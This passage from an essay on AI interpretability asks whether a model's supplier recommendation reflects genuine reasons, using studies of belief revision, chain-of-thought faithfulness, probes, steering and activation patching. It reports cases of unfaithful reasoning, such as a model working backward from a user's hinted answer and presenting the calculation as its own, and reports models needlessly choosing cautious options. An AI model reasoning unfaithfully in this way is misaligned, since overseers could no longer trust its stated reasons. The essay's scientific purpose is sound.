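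Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points less accurate when new facts defeated its conclusion than when they supported it. Extended reasoning reduced the gap to under 1 point. The models had stated their earlier answers in the same conversation, so they may have been sticking to those answers rather than to the defeated premise. The clinic can avoid this by putting the undercutter in the original prompt.

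Skill at analysing arguments doesn't guarantee revision either. In Deveci and colleagues' formal puzzles, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% overall but only 57.5% of those that required identifying what had defeated a conclusion's support. Training on such puzzles raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 20.4% to 53.3%. But on Belief-R, a separate test of belief revision, the trained model almost never gave up an earlier conclusion when new evidence warranted it.

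A statement can still influence a model's answer after the prompt has corrected it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used prompts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the probability of the old value relative to the correct one was about 2 to 10 times as high as in a control, though the models could still favour the correct value.

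### Changed goals and irrelevant facts

Someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should drive, because the car has to be there, but many chatbots recommend walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the right answer is ambiguous. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it treats driving as the safe option. Changing the goal separates these explanations. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is better, and a model that still answers "drive" resembles the cautious model in the supplier example.

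Li and colleagues compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop in seven open models, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Let s be the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", and d the distance. If the goal governed the choice, s would be negative at every distance for the car wash. Instead, the results roughly followed

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

Here δ is negative and hardly depends on distance. The preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for a car only shifted it towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving to a car wash 100 metres away. It got this right because it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough.

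The goal did influence these models, but only as one factor among others. In the supplier example, uptake requires the goal to determine which way the audit counts. For the tracker, adding the audit sentence raises the probability of A by 60 percentage points when the vials are for patients and lowers it by 15 when they are for training. If the training goal only made a model slightly less likely to choose A, adding the audit sentence could still raise the probability of A under that goal.

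Li and colleagues' CORE-100 test keeps the goal fixed and changes a fact that matters to it. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, but a lamp isn't. They score a model's selectivity as

S = P(demanding option | needed) − P(demanding option | not needed)

Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the demanding option when the task needed it, but also chose it 18% of the time when the task didn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.88. Human raters scored 0.87, but this figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to select the questions. All ten models chose the demanding option when it wasn't needed more often than they failed to choose it when it was, so counting only the questions that needed it overstates every model's performance.

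When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, its accuracy barely changed in cases where the demanding option was needed, but it chose that option needlessly 31 percentage points more often. Testing only the cases that need the demanding option can therefore make a useless fix look harmless.

Goals can change by degrees too. Smolin and Wilder told models how costly different errors were. If missing a case of kidney disease is r times as costly as a needless test, the model should recommend testing whenever the probability of disease exceeds

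1 / (r + 1)

For r = 9, the threshold is 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off.

An unchanged decision is also hard to interpret, because even someone who takes a probability seriously should change their decision only if the probability crosses the relevant threshold. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increased probability in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. In the other cases, the increase may have had too little influence, or it may not have crossed the threshold.

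Other experiments, like the third-firm variant, add information that should have no effect. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 science questions with evidence that belonged to other questions. Its stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. Newer models often do better. Sadhu and colleagues told models about exceptions that applied only to a neighbouring branch of a category hierarchy. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer 36% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so less than 1% of the time.

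However, GPT-5.1 may have passed only because it rarely changes its answers, since it also kept nearly all its conclusions in the other task after they were defeated. To tell whether a model is responding to relevance or just rarely changes its answers, we have to test the same model on both changes that should alter its answer and changes that shouldn't.

### From a general pattern to a single answer

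The variants show how a model tends to respond, but the clinic wants to know why it gave one particular recommendation. Because the program samples its answers, even the tracker's general tendency may not explain a single recommendation. To see how much the averages leave open, we can assume there is a fact about what each random draw would have produced without the audit sentence, though Beckers would rather not assume such facts. Out of 100 draws, the tracker recommends A on 90 with the sentence and on 30 without it. Between 60 and 70 of those draws must therefore give A only when the sentence is present. A particular recommendation of A then had a 67% (60/90) to 78% (70/90) chance of depending on the audit sentence. In at least 22% of the cases where the tracker recommended A, it would have done so without the sentence.

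Two runs on the same prompt can also reach their answers in different ways. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answer depends partly on which reasoning it has just written. So the prompt variants could show that the model has a strong general tendency to respond to whether a premise bears on the question, even if the run that produced the clinic's advice was driven by caution.

Several routes can operate in one run. Suppose a model tracks bearing in half its runs and becomes cautious in the other half. Based on the table, it would recommend A after the undercutter with probability 0.575, halfway between 0.35 and 0.80. A model in which both routes contribute to every answer could have the same average, but all its recommendations would rest partly on the audit, whereas the first model's would rest on the audit in some runs and be deviant in others.

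A model can also recognise what matters and still fail to use it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that make no practical sense, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, and surrounded the problem with numbers that prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GLM-5.1 went along with the request in 86.2% of the cases where it noticed the problem. After failing, models could often state the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading task. The researchers had selected requests that made models fail, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

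Slips can also occur on a variant. A pharmacist might choose A because of the audit, then overlook a note that the auditors had mixed up their samples. That oversight wouldn't show that the audit had never been her reason. The clinic could check whether the model has made a similar slip by making the undercutter more prominent. If the model then stops relying on the audit, it had probably overlooked the undercutter. If it states that the audit has no bearing on B and still recommends A as often as before, an oversight is a less plausible explanation.

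People fail some variants even when they have noticed the change. Misinformation in memory can affect their later inferences, which psychologists call the continued influence effect (Johnson and Seifert 1994, cited in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). People are also slow to change goals. In a game described in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players kept pursuing a goal long after a better one was available. If having a reason required passing all six variants, people would often not have one.

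If a pharmacist still feels uneasy about B after learning of the mix-up, the audit may well have been her reason for choosing A. Her unease is left over from a judgement about B and would show up as a small retained effect after the undercutter. But it shouldn't make her avoid B because of contamination at another firm, or prefer A's clean vials for a lesson that needs contaminated ones. The invented cautious model does both, and most of the original effect remains each time.

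## Can written reasoning or internal measurements show which route was taken?

Besides varying the prompt, the clinic can examine the run that produced the advice it received. The model wrote a chain of thought before recommending supplier A, and anyone with access to the weights can record and alter the network's activations.

The chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation the clinic asks for afterwards. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks which number it chose. Suppose the program always takes the most probable token until that last question, then samples the final reply at random. The model is in the same state before the final reply every time the game is repeated, yet it may name different numbers, so it can't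 have chosen a particular number beforehand. Likewise, if the clinic asks the model why it recommended A, the question changes the model's state, and the reply may give a reason that played no part in the recommendation.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

Even a chain of thought can come too late to determine the answer, if the network has already computed it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible or whether a sentence contained an anachronism.

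They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. In a chosen layer, they averaged the activations from runs that ended in "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The more closely the activations for a new question point in this direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". Researchers call this measurement a probe. Given one question that a model went on to answer "yes" and one that it went on to answer "no", the probe distinguished them correctly more than 90% of the time on most tasks, but only 69% to 88% of the time on logic puzzles, where written reasoning improved accuracy the most.

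To find out whether this direction affects answers, they added a multiple of it to the activations throughout the reasoning:

x̃ = x + αw

Here x is the original state, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Steering along w reversed more than half of the answers that the models had originally got right. Pushing in random directions was less effective, but it also reversed some answers, because a large enough disturbance makes a model guess, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time.

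Some steered models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that this was implausible. Others invented a premise to fit the new answer. One was given the premise that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and concluded that Ada had come first. Another language model classified a sample of 200 reversed answers. It found only a conclusion that didn't follow in 40 of them, only an invented premise in 47, and both faults in 108, so steering often damaged the reasoning as a whole.

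Cox and colleagues argue that the unsupported conclusions show that the answer bypassed the written reasoning. That seems right for those cases. The invented premises are harder to interpret, because the steering continued while the model wrote, and a false premise may have helped produce the answer it supported.

Their other results show that written reasoning can matter even when the answer is predictable beforehand. On the anachronism questions, where the probe predicted answers almost perfectly, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 14% of answers, while replacing it with similar reasoning containing a mistake changed 52% to 78%. The models could mostly reach their answers without the reasoning, but bad reasoning could still change those answers. Steering also had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

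Suppose a probe showed that the clinic's model already favoured A before it wrote a word. Its chain of thought might then have contributed little, but the audit could still be its reason for choosing A. Similarly, a pharmacist may see at once that contamination rules out B and write out the argument only because her manager wants one. The model has processed the whole prompt before it starts to write, so it could already have worked out that B's vials are unsafe, or it could have merely reacted to the word "contamination". The probe would not distinguish between these possibilities, because it only shows when the model favoured A.

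### When further reasoning stops mattering

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, followed answers as they formed during the reasoning. They cut off a chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its favoured answer after i sentences, the contribution of sentence i is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They called the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. When GPT-OSS-20B solved maths problems, that increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Depending on the task, this model reached the boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, while a Gemma 4 model often reached it after only 13% to 23%. After the boundary, models frequently expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but the answer they gave when forced to answer stayed the same.

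To test the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison is uneven, because a model with damaged later reasoning could still read the intact earlier part. Damaging half of the numbers in the later reasoning changed 28% of the answers, so it can affect the answer when it goes wrong, although Scalena and colleagues call it epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer. They warn that they measured only the answers models gave when forced, and that the later reasoning may have other uses. They left out questions that a model could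 answer correctly without any reasoning.

The clinic could cut off its model's reasoning in the same way. If the model was already committed to A before its reasoning mentioned the audit, discussing the audit probably made little difference, though the sentence about it in the prompt might have. If the model committed to A just as it discussed the audit, this would fit uptake. But the discussion would also have repeated the word "contamination", which might have had the same effect by association.

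### Transplanted reasoning

Reasoning may influence an answer whether or not it fits the question. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned about it and moved left, right, up or down.

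The belief-action gap measures how far a move falls short of the best move, given where the model seems to believe it is. Let s be a possible state of the game, T(s, a) the state that move a leads to, and g the value that the model seems to give a state. The gap for move a is then

R = maxₐ′ E[ g(T(s, a′)) ] − E[ g(T(s, a)) ]

The averages E are over the states that a probe reads from the activations. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probe located the model less accurately afterwards. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred the values from the model's own moves, and the inferred values predicted fewer than half of its moves in new states. Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved into a wall, although it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. A model might likewise represent the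 danger of B's vials correctly while something else determines its recommendation.

Okcu and colleagues then combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. Forced to choose, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in response to the prompt.

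So the reasoning had a strong influence, but this doesn't establish uptake. The reasoning had been written for another situation and conflicted with the grid in the prompt. Still, there are some grounds for the model to rely on it, as people rely on notes in their own handwriting, because the model normally writes its own reasoning.

A single sentence could have nearly as much influence. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and inserted "Looking at the grid again, the correct move here is", followed by the model's second choice, without giving a reason for the move. When the move it would otherwise have chosen had a probability below 70%, the model always switched to the inserted move. When the probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in only 9.6% of cases.

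An assertion like this could count as testimony, but testimony should lose its influence when something undercuts it. In a further test, the researchers told the model to disregard the transplanted reasoning, and its choice changed in only 5.8% of cases. This suggests the reasoning influenced the model whether or not the model had good reason to rely on it. However, the model had to choose immediately, without reasoning again. Experimenters could test for uptake by letting the model continue reasoning and comparing transplanted reasoning that happens to fit the new position with reasoning that doesn't.

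Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, found a similar problem in two other models. Each model had to choose one of six actions for an event, using a record that indicated the right one. When the record came from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini still followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. A simple program that checked whether the record belonged to the event reduced both figures to 3.3%. The record controlled the action, mostly regardless of whether it applied to the event. Jia makes no claim about the mechanism inside the models.

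### Looking inside the network

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends checking chains of thought against a model's internals, for example by activation patching. This technique replaces part of the network's state in one run with the corresponding part from another run, which lets experimenters estimate path-specific effects.

To patch the supplier example, an experimenter would first run the prompt with the audit sentence and record the activations. The second prompt would have a harmless sentence of the same length in its place. The experimenter would run this prompt too, but insert the recorded activations at one point, say at B's name in a middle layer. Suppose the model recommends A with probability 0.90 in the first run, 0.30 in the second, and 0.75 in the second with the patch. The patch has then restored three quarters of the audit sentence's effect:

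(0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.75

The experimenter would still need to find out what the patched state represents. It might be a judgement that B's vials are unsafe, or an aversion to any name that appears near "contamination". Inserting the same state into a prompt that asks for contaminated vials to use in a lesson could help tell these apart, because the judgement should now favour B, while the aversion would still count against B.

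A patch can also test whether the network uses information that a probe finds. Okcu and colleagues could predict quite well how decided GPT-OSS-20B was from its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. But when they added a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random direction. Replacing the whole state over those tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. Information can therefore be easy to read at a point in the network where changing it has little effect, at least with the methods they tried.

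Patching tests one suspected route at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to look for routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the network out of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to recognisable things, such as a particular number or a kind of word. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output, kept the strongest contributions and grouped related features by hand to produce a diagram of how the prompt led to the answer. Because the copy is approximate, they checked the diagram's predictions by activating, suppressing or swapping features in the original network.

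In one case, a user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model couldn't work out the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. The diagram showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer, which the model had divided by 5 to find a cosine that would give 4.

This is unfaithful in the ordinary way, because the model based its calculation on the user's answer but presented the calculation as its own. The diagram also shows that the model started from the conclusion and constructed a premise for it, whereas deleting the hint could only have shown that the hint mattered. A diagram of the supplier case might similarly show that a preference for A formed first and led the network to look for a fact supporting A.

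### When a test changes the route

Interventions have their own problem, which Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) demonstrated with simple arithmetic in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. For example, it would add 111 and 435 by writing 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They put 256 such sums into identical wording and edited one number at a time. If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relied on that number should continue with 641.

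Averaged over five steps, the model followed such edits only 39.3% of the time. Even in the step that only required copying the finished sum, it followed the edit only about half the time. At face value, this suggests that the model does not use much of its written calculation to reach its answer.

But the model often corrected for the edits. The researchers let it continue writing and read 60 of the results. In 44, it explicitly corrected the error, and in two it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the other 14, it reached the right answer but mentioned the error only later or not at all. One of these 14 sums was 252 + 175. An edit made the model add 500 instead of 175, and it then subtracted 325 to reach 427.

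Kang and colleagues suspected that when the model detected an edit, this changed how it calculated. They examined the step that adds the tens, such as 511 + 30. They first altered the number's activations in one layer at a time, rather than editing the text. This mostly changed the next sum as expected in layers 5 to 19, but usually not in earlier or later layers. Perhaps the early layers check whether a number fits, while the last layers come too late to affect the sum.

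They then tested whether the model was directing its attention away from edited numbers. They recorded its attention pattern in unedited runs on 20 other sums and forced it to use the same pattern when it read an edited number. As a control, they also forced it to use patterns from edited runs.

| Attention while the model reads the edited number | How often it follows the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
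| Frozen in the pattern from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Frozen in the pattern from edited runs | 14.7% |

The control shows that freezing attention doesn't by itself make the model follow edits. The likely explanation is that the model usually relies on an unedited number, and that editing the number shifts the model's attention elsewhere.

The running total, 511, appears twice in the text, as the result of the first step and at the start of the next. Changing only the second copy had an effect 21.1% of the time, and changing only the first had an effect 9.4% of the time. When the researchers changed both, the model followed the edit every time. The model seems to have treated the total as unreliable when the two copies disagreed. A careful person who found 511 on one line and 611 on the next would do the same, and this wouldn't show that she had been ignoring her working.

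So when a model doesn't follow an edit, the original text may still have played its apparent role in the unedited run. The clinic can reduce this problem by keeping each version of its prompt consistent, changing every sentence that mentions the audit's finding when it changes the finding itself. Edits to a model's own reasoning are riskier because they can easily conflict with what the model has already computed.

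These results are limited because addition is easy enough that the model can often do it without writing anything down, and because borrowed attention patterns are artificial. The 73.3% is therefore only an estimate of how much the model normally relies on the number. The probabilities of the possible next numbers also suggest that, in most cases, the model was both calculating from the text and drawing on the correct answer, and that an edit shifted the balance between the two. A recommendation could similarly come from both uptake and caution, and an intervention could change how much each contributes.

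### False negatives and false positives

In some networks, when researchers disable a component, others take over its work, so the disabled component looks unimportant even though it normally does the job. The deletion test gives a similar false negative when it fails to detect the audit's influence because the prompt also mentions a recall. With a disabled component, though, the substitute may have been inactive until the intervention.

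Patching can also produce false positives. As Kang and colleagues note, Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing a representation that normally plays no role in an answer can change the output by activating a dormant pathway.

Two numbers are enough to show how this can happen. Let u be 1 when the prompt contains the audit sentence and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose that no later part of the network uses u. Let v be a number that would affect the recommendation, but that is 0 in both runs. The state (u, v) is then (1, 0) with the sentence and (0, 0) without it. Instead of replacing the whole state, an experimenter patches only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The part of (1, 0) in that direction is

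½ · (1, 1) = (½, ½)

In the patched run, v is therefore ½ and the recommendation changes. This makes the audit seem to work through this part of the network, although v was 0 with or without the audit in the prompt. Replacing the whole state would have left v at 0 and exposed the mistake.

For the same reason, artificially making a network more cautious shows only that caution can produce the clinic's recommendation, not that it did. A better test would keep the audit sentence in place and hold caution at its usual level, as with the "desperate" pattern.

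### Can science identify the right route?

If researchers solved these problems, they could give the clinic an accurate diagram of every route from the audit to the recommendation. Some philosophers have hoped that science could then identify the right routes. Keil quotes Alvin Goldman, who held in 1970 that wants and beliefs cause intentional actions in a characteristic way. Goldman thought that describing this way fully would require a great deal of neurophysiology, and that it was unfair to demand this from a philosophical analysis. David Armstrong compared the mind to a computer. If a computer's internal processes are disorganised, one state may lead to another, but not in the standard way for that computer. On Armstrong's view, something similar goes wrong in the climber.

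Keil replies that there is no natural line between normal and deviant causal chains. The climber's deliberation works normally, and his nervousness follows the ordinary laws of physiology. To look for a physical feature that deviant chains share, scientists would first need the deviant ones picked out by asking what people did intentionally, and those cases might turn out to have no physical feature in common. Keil allows that Alfred Mele may be right about basic deviance, and that cases like the climber's may involve a recognisable fault in the control of movement. But no such fault could explain the gunman's case, because his body worked normally and the pigs killed his victim.

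Keil's objection applies to circuit diagrams too, since an arrow means the same thing on the caution route as on the uptake route. Armstrong's appeal to standard practices doesn't help either. If caution determined most of a model's recommendations about suppliers, it would be the model's standard practice, and a recommendation based on the evidence would be the exception.

In the addition experiment, the standard for following an edited step came from arithmetic. Kang and colleagues knew that a model following the step would continue with 641 because 611 + 30 is 641, and they could not have learned this by measuring the network. No rule for choosing suppliers is as exact, but the clinic can still say how the audit bears on the choice, and how this would change if the facts or the goal were different. Researchers rely on such a standard whenever they label a group of features "B's vials are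 unsafe". They expect a state with that label to respond to evidence about B's vials and to count against B when patients need safe ones. If the diagram seems to show which route is the right one, this is partly because the researchers already used the standard to label it.

Diagrams might help philosophers revise their standard as well as show where it applies. Doctors need some idea of what a heart is for before a scan can show that one is diseased, but scans have also revealed diseases that nobody had suspected. A diagram might show that concern for patients and general caution share most of their features in a particular network. There might then be no clear answer to which one produced a recommendation, and anyone who wanted to keep the distinction would have to redraw it.

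A diagram could also distinguish between models that behave alike. One model might follow the evidence through a general ability, and another through the thousands of narrow associations that posed a problem for Wedgwood's account. Testing the models on a limited set of prompts might never show this difference.

The clinic would need variants of the prompt as well as a diagram of its own run. The variants could show that one group of features tracks whether B's vials are safe and that another responds to any alarming news. The diagram could then show which of these groups the audit acted through when the model recommended A.
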